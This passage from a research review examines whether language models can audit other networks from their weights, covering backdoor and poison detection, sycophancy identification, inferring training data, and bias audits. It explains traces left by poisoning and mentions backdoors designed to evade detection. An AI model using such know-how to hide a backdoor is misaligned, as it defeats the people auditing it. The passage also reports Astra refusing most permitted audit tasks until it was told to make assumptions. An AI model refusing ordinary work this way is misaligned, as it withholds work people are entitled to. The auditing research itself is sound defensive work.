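A more serious limitation is that a fifth of the test texts contained the trigger, and Kumar used labels for those texts to choose the best feature. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has no such texts or labels. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) has the same limitation, since it finds backdoor features by running a clean and a backdoored model on identical prompts that contain the trigger. These methods can help explain a known backdoor, but they don't test whether activations can reveal an unknown one.

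A fair test would give both kinds of detector the same small models and only trigger-free text. Kabra and colleagues' target models would be a poor choice if the auditor could also make up inputs. A vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and an input of four positions allow only 4,000 placements of a one-token trigger, and a computer could try each in many contexts within minutes. Weight inspection is needed most in models with long inputs and large vocabularies, where such a search is impossible, but evidence from TrojAI suggests that weight inspection works less well as models grow.

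## Inferring training data and hidden behaviour from weights

A backdoor detector checks for one property that its designers chose in advance. An auditor who receives a model without its training data may want to know more, such as what data the model was trained on and how it behaves. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a general-purpose language model could infer this from weights. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the weights of other networks and asked what each network did. Unlike Kabra and colleagues, who had trained Qwen to read weights, they used Astra without further training.

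Their best-known result comes from small networks that play simplified computer games. Astra identified all four games without tools or a list of candidates, and was 99% confident that one network of 17,253 weights played Breakout. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, cautions that the post's eight experiments aren't equally strong, since some cover thousands of trials and others rest on three or four correct answers. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, argues for judging the ability to read raw weights without tools separately from the ability to analyse them with code. Astra could use code in the tests on language models.

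### Guessing the training language

Takehi and colleagues tested Astra on three character-level transformers with 7.2 million parameters each, one trained on Python code, one on romanised Japanese and one on English. They gave Astra only the four middle blocks, so nothing connected the weights to characters. Astra named the right language in both attempts on each model. It couldn't have done this by always giving the same answer, because each model was trained on a different language.

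Kundu repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5 on models of almost the same size. Claude found the models' induction heads but answered "English" in all 15 runs, with a confidence of only 0.3 to 0.4. Its five correct answers on the English model are therefore not evidence that it read the language from the weights.

Claude estimated how many directions in the residual stream distinguish characters, and got about 75 to 100 for the Python model and 26 to 38 for the other two. The weights therefore contained a signal that set the Python model apart, but Claude misinterpreted it. It argued that the Python model's count fell off too gradually for source code, which often uses all of the roughly 95 printable characters. It never considered romanised Japanese. An auditor with reference models trained on known languages might have done better by comparing the counts directly.

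As with the induction heads, the two studies differ too much to show which reader is better. The six correct answers in the original also come from only three networks.

Another of Kundu's tests shows how strongly familiar input and output sizes can influence Claude's answer. Kundu trained small networks on four standard control tasks and padded their inputs and outputs to a common size so that size wouldn't reveal the task. The first version had eight inputs and four outputs, which happens to match LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu then changed the size to ten inputs and five outputs, which matches a different benchmark, and Claude wrongly named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. Only the other seven responses mentioned padding or unused inputs, and all seven were correct.

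### Traces of what the training data lacked

Unused inputs are easy to find because training leaves their weights alone. For a weight from input i to a first-layer unit j, the gradient is

xᵢδⱼ

where xᵢ is the input and δⱼ is how quickly the loss changes with the total input to unit j. If xᵢ is zero in every training example, the gradient is always zero and the weight keeps its random starting value, unless the training method also shrinks all weights. An unusually small or random-looking row of weights therefore suggests that an input never occurred.

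This explains much of the success with games. Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that each input stood for one cell of the game's grid, and that the prompt labelled the inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". Three lines of Python can turn the size of the weights leaving each cell into a heatmap, and a person can recognise most of the games this way. In Breakout, for example, the player's weights are large only along the bottom row, where the paddle moves.

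Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, confirmed that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could name the games, and that both fell to chance when the weights were shuffled within each matrix. They then trained networks on three games of their own, including Whac-A-Mole, in which moles appear in nine holes. One network with little training had used only six of the holes, and Astra identified exactly those six. This is good evidence that facts about a network's training can be recovered from its weights.

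Astra was much worse at working out the rules. It inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand still and use the "no-op" action. In a game about an asteroid falling towards a spaceship, it did not identify the ship as the source of the bullets. In one of three runs on a third game, it did infer that "up" and "down" must fire shots, because those actions had strong weights but the player never left the middle row. The first layer shows where objects appeared, but working out the rules requires knowing how later layers combine that information.

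### Groups from the weights, names from memory

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, separated what Claude read in the weights of image classifiers from what it remembered. Claude received the weights as text, with no tools, dataset name or class names. The classifiers had about 125,000 parameters and weren't transformers, but the same control would work on any network with unlabelled outputs.

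One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Claude identified the dataset with 90% confidence. It also found that the output weights separate classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the other six. In CIFAR-10's standard class order, these four are vehicles and the rest are animals.

Ahmed then reordered the outputs to put the vehicles at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. This changes the numbering but not the network's computation. Claude found the same group at its new positions, so it had read the grouping from the weights. But it still named the classes in the standard order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. For example, it took automobiles and trucks for deer and horses.

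In principle, a reader could trace each output back to the pixels and recognise a truck at any position. If a transformer's embeddings are missing, a reader can't do even this, because the inputs are unlabelled too.

Claude made a similar mistake with a network trained on satellite images to 99.57% accuracy. It correctly found a green feature that favours output 4, which stands for trees, but it took the network for a CIFAR-10 classifier and called the output "frog". It was 70% confident that the images were animal photos. After Ahmed shuffled the weights of the original CIFAR-10 network, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though its confidence fell to 45%.

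Claude was better at working out how long a network had trained. Some layers keep a running variance that starts at 1 and retains 90% of its previous value at each update. After three updates, the starting value contributes 0.9³ = 0.729. In networks that Ahmed had stopped after three updates, Claude noticed values near 0.729 and inferred the number of updates.

It also correctly inferred that one dataset was greyscale, but from weak evidence. Greyscale images have identical red, green and blue channels, so the weights for all three receive the same gradients. The differences between those weights therefore can't exceed 0.385, the limit set by their random starting values. The largest differences were 0.367 and 0.345 in two networks trained on greyscale images, but two networks trained on colour photographs of food also stayed just below the limit, at 0.383 and 0.382.

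Most of Ahmed's tests used a single run, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be impossible for any reader. The tests show what Claude did without tools, but they don't establish how much anyone could learn from these weights.

### Which of two models is sycophantic?

Takehi et al. and Kundu both tested whether a language model could identify which of two fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M models was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with the user even when the user was wrong. The Gemma models have 270 million parameters, about 38 times as many as the character-level models.

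| Study and reader | From weights | With attention patterns on prompts the reader wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues, Astra | 0 of 4 attempts | All three pairs |
| Kundu, Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 of 6 attempts, three pairs | 6 of 6 attempts, three pairs |

Kundu trained both models in each pair on the same questions, each with a tentative suggestion from the user. One learned to give the correct answer and the other to repeat the suggestion. Claude couldn't tell which was which from the size of the difference between them. It then computed each head's OV circuit from the embedding to the output and compared how strongly the heads copied answer labels, such as "A" or "3", with how strongly they copied random tokens. In one model, the late heads copied labels much more strongly, so Claude chose it as the one that repeats the suggestion.

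This calculation was possible because Kundu supplied the embedding matrix and the vocabulary. Astra's answer mentions changes to output weights for numbers, so Astra may have had the output layer too, but the original post doesn't say so explicitly.

Kundu's models may also have been easier to tell apart. The sycophantic models always agreed with the user, while the honest models were no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, about half of which used letters as labels and the rest numbers. Claude was therefore comparing a model that copied suggestions with one that mostly didn't, and copying is one of the easiest behaviours to read from attention weights.

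The scores differ less than they seem to. Someone guessing would get all four attempts wrong one time in 16, and all three of Kundu's pairs right one time in eight. The second attempt on each pair adds little evidence because Claude named the same head both times.

Claude's claims about where the sycophancy was located are better supported when it could see attention patterns. It named head 12.1 for two pairs and head 11.2 for the third. On 200 new prompts, these heads ranked first or second out of 72 by how much more they attended to the suggestion in the sycophantic model. When Claude saw only the weights, it named heads in layers 16 and 17, which failed Kundu's attention test in all six runs. That test can't rule out Claude's explanation, because the explanation was about what the heads write, but nobody tested it by removing the heads.

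In both studies, the reader knew which behaviour to look for and that one model in the pair had it. An auditor with a single unfamiliar model doesn't know what behaviour to look for or whether the model has it.

### Poisoned models

Goworek and colleagues told Astra only that one of two 190-million-parameter versions of Olmo 3 was poisoned. The poisoned model had learned to write gibberish after a particular keyword. Astra could read the weights as text but couldn't run code.

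Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples were mixed in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they came in a separate stage at the end. Guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time.

In the 10 successful runs, the evidence was a small set of rare tokens. Their embeddings had changed during training in the poisoned model but still looked random in the clean one, much like the unused inputs in the game networks. The tokens probably came from the gibberish, which Goworek and colleagues had drawn from the whole vocabulary, though Astra took them for the trigger. A poison that made the model write ordinary but false sentences wouldn't leave this trace.

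They also tested adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra distinguished a malicious personality, such as a scammer, from a harmless one in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do this well only about 1% of the time, but the cases came from just four adapters. On adapters with a backdoor, Astra scored 13 and 17 out of 32 at two levels of reasoning effort, which is no better than chance. It never identified a trigger or described the malicious behaviour. Some of these failures might be due to the ban on code, since most successful weight analyses in language models depend on matrix products.

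### Weight access or the ability to compute?

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separately varied access to the weights and to a calculator. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated hospital patients and planted a known relationship in the data. In some networks, risk rose once a laboratory value passed 6, and in others only when two values were both high. Astra had to describe what each network computed.

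Without tools, Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it found the threshold in all three runs but the interaction in only one of three. In the two failed runs, Astra used a straight-line approximation of the network around an average patient instead of completing the full calculation.

Such an approximation can't represent an interaction. To measure one, you compare the network's output f at high and low values of both inputs:

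f(8, 8) − f(8, 2) − f(2, 8) + f(2, 2)

For the planted relationship, this is about 1.6 in log-odds. For any function of the form a + bx + cy, the terms cancel to zero, however accurately Astra calculated b and c.

Liu and Yang then gave Astra a tool that could run calculations. Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, including on networks with 38,401 weights, and reported no false relationship in 21 runs on networks without one. It did equally well when the tool hid the weights and gave only the network's predictions, so the improvement came from computation, with no measurable benefit from access to the weights.

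This is a strong result for these networks, but it depends on their having at most 20 inputs, all with known names and ranges, so an auditor can vary any pair and look for an interaction. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, and a backdoor may respond to only a few of them.

Liu and Yang also ran an audit for bias. They trained a network on records that missed some deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. The network learned to put this group's odds of death at about a fifth of the correct value. With the calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs. A script without a language model did as well as the other GPT models they tested.

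Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks before Liu and Yang added an instruction to make reasonable assumptions. One reason it gave was that nobody can call a group's predicted risk too low without a reference for comparison. Liu and Yang accept that this is mathematically correct. They could confirm the bias because they had also trained a network on complete records. A real auditor who found the same pattern would need outcome data or medical knowledge to tell whether the prediction was wrong or the group really had a lower risk.

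### Substitutes for the training data

An auditor who can run the model can try to replace the missing data. Invented inputs work well when the auditor already knows what to test for. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu et al., 2026) studies how Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, which tends to repeat itself until it runs out of space. Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, used them to find a direction in the activations that represents looping, and edited the weights based on that direction. Wang and colleagues found that this direction worked substantially better than one built from Qwen's real outputs. This is probably because the invented pairs differ in little except repetition, while real outputs differ in many other ways.

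The prompt had mentioned looping as a possibility, and Astra confirmed it by reading Qwen's real outputs, so Astra didn't discover the problem through the invented texts. Invented inputs can also be too unlike the training data to activate what the auditor is looking for, as Kundu found when uniformly random characters failed to reveal two models' induction heads.

Public text is a natural substitute for the training data of a general language model. OpenAI never released the text it used to train GPT-2, so both Kamoda et al. and Gibson checked their weight analyses on OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. This works for common properties such as British spelling, but doesn't help with private documents or poisoned examples. An SAE trained on public text may also learn regularities of that text that the model never uses.

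*FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains SAEs on text sampled from the model under study, so it needs no outside dataset, though it still requires running the model. Scoring virtual weights on generated text can't reveal harmful virtual weights, and this method has the same limitation.

Sampling text from a model could occasionally reveal a backdoor. Suppose a model learned to write a trigger in one document out of every 100,000. The chance of the trigger appearing at least once in 100,000 sampled documents is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%, and sampling 300,000 documents would raise it to 95%. The auditor would still have to notice the trigger. If the attacker trained the model only on responses, not on the prompts that contain the trigger, training would not have taught it to write the trigger. Sampling also can't be used on the small classifiers that Kabra and colleagues studied, because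 they don't generate text.

### What access does each question need?

The table lists the least access with which a study obtained a useful answer, or the access that would still be missing.

| Audit question | Access | Result behind the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Has the network been trained? | Weights and a description of the inputs and outputs | Claude recognised all 10 untrained networks in Kundu's tests of game, control and image networks |
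| Which heads copy earlier text? | Weight arrays | Claude included the measured induction head in 15 of 15 runs in Kundu's study, along with some extra heads |
| What language was it trained on? | Weight arrays, but not reliably | 6 of 6 for Astra in the study by Takehi and colleagues; 5 of 15 for Claude in Kundu's |
| Which inputs occurred in training? | Weights with named inputs | Astra found the six holes used in Whac-A-Mole, as Goworek and colleagues report |
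| What do the outputs mean? | Names for the outputs, or a successful trace back to known inputs | Claude misnamed all nine class pairs it interpreted after Ahmed reordered the outputs |
| Which of two models copies the user's suggestion? | Weights, embeddings and vocabulary; attention patterns to locate the heads | Three of three pairs in Kundu's study |
| Which of two models is poisoned? | Weights and vocabulary, if the poison changed rare tokens | 10 of 10 for poison throughout training, 7 of 10 for poison at the end, in the study by Goworek and colleagues |
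| What is part of the trigger? | The suspect's weights, a trusted base model and several clean fine-tuned models | Khilar ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, but for none designed to evade the method |
| Does the model treat a subgroup differently? | Predictions on invented inputs, if there are few inputs with known meanings | Planted relationships were as easy to find without the weights in Liu and Yang's study, and Astra found the biased subgroup in six of six runs |
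| Which connections make predictions worse? | Real text with the actual next tokens | Turner and colleagues could identify the weight from "IN" to "utions" as harmful because "utions" never followed "IN" |

### From tiny models to large ones

Model size quickly limits a reader without tools. In the clinical study, Astra was already unreliable at 3,457 weights, far fewer than any useful language model has. With a calculator it showed no decline up to 38,401 weights, so the first limit is arithmetic. Matrix products can be used on much larger models, as in the label-copying calculation on Gemma 3 270M. But someone has to choose which products to compute, and larger models have more components and more ways for them to interact.

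How a network was made also matters. Goworek and colleagues note that only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero in the Breakout network that Astra wrote, without any training, for Takehi and colleagues. They had Astra and Claude each translate into Python a Breakout network that Astra had written, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra did far worse on the trained networks for new games, though the comparison isn't quite fair because Astra could use code only on the hand-written network. Success at reading a tiny hand-written network is therefore poor evidence that a reader will succeed on a trained one, even one of the same size.

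*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) evaluated language models on 42 weight-reading and editing tasks, using networks with 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. The best of these models could interpret small networks without running them. They couldn't yet repair language models or compress them without data, and they couldn't distinguish an impossible edit from a difficult one.

Calculations with a fixed meaning, such as testing whether a head copies or which tokens a direction promotes, are the most likely to carry over to large models. Listing every input won't work at that scale, and recognising a familiar dataset from a network's shape is of little use for a model trained on a mixture of many kinds of data. The sycophancy and poisoning tests give some reason to think that weights can help an auditor choose between two language models with hundreds of millions of parameters. None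 of them shows that an auditor can discover an unknown behaviour in a single model of that size from its weights alone.
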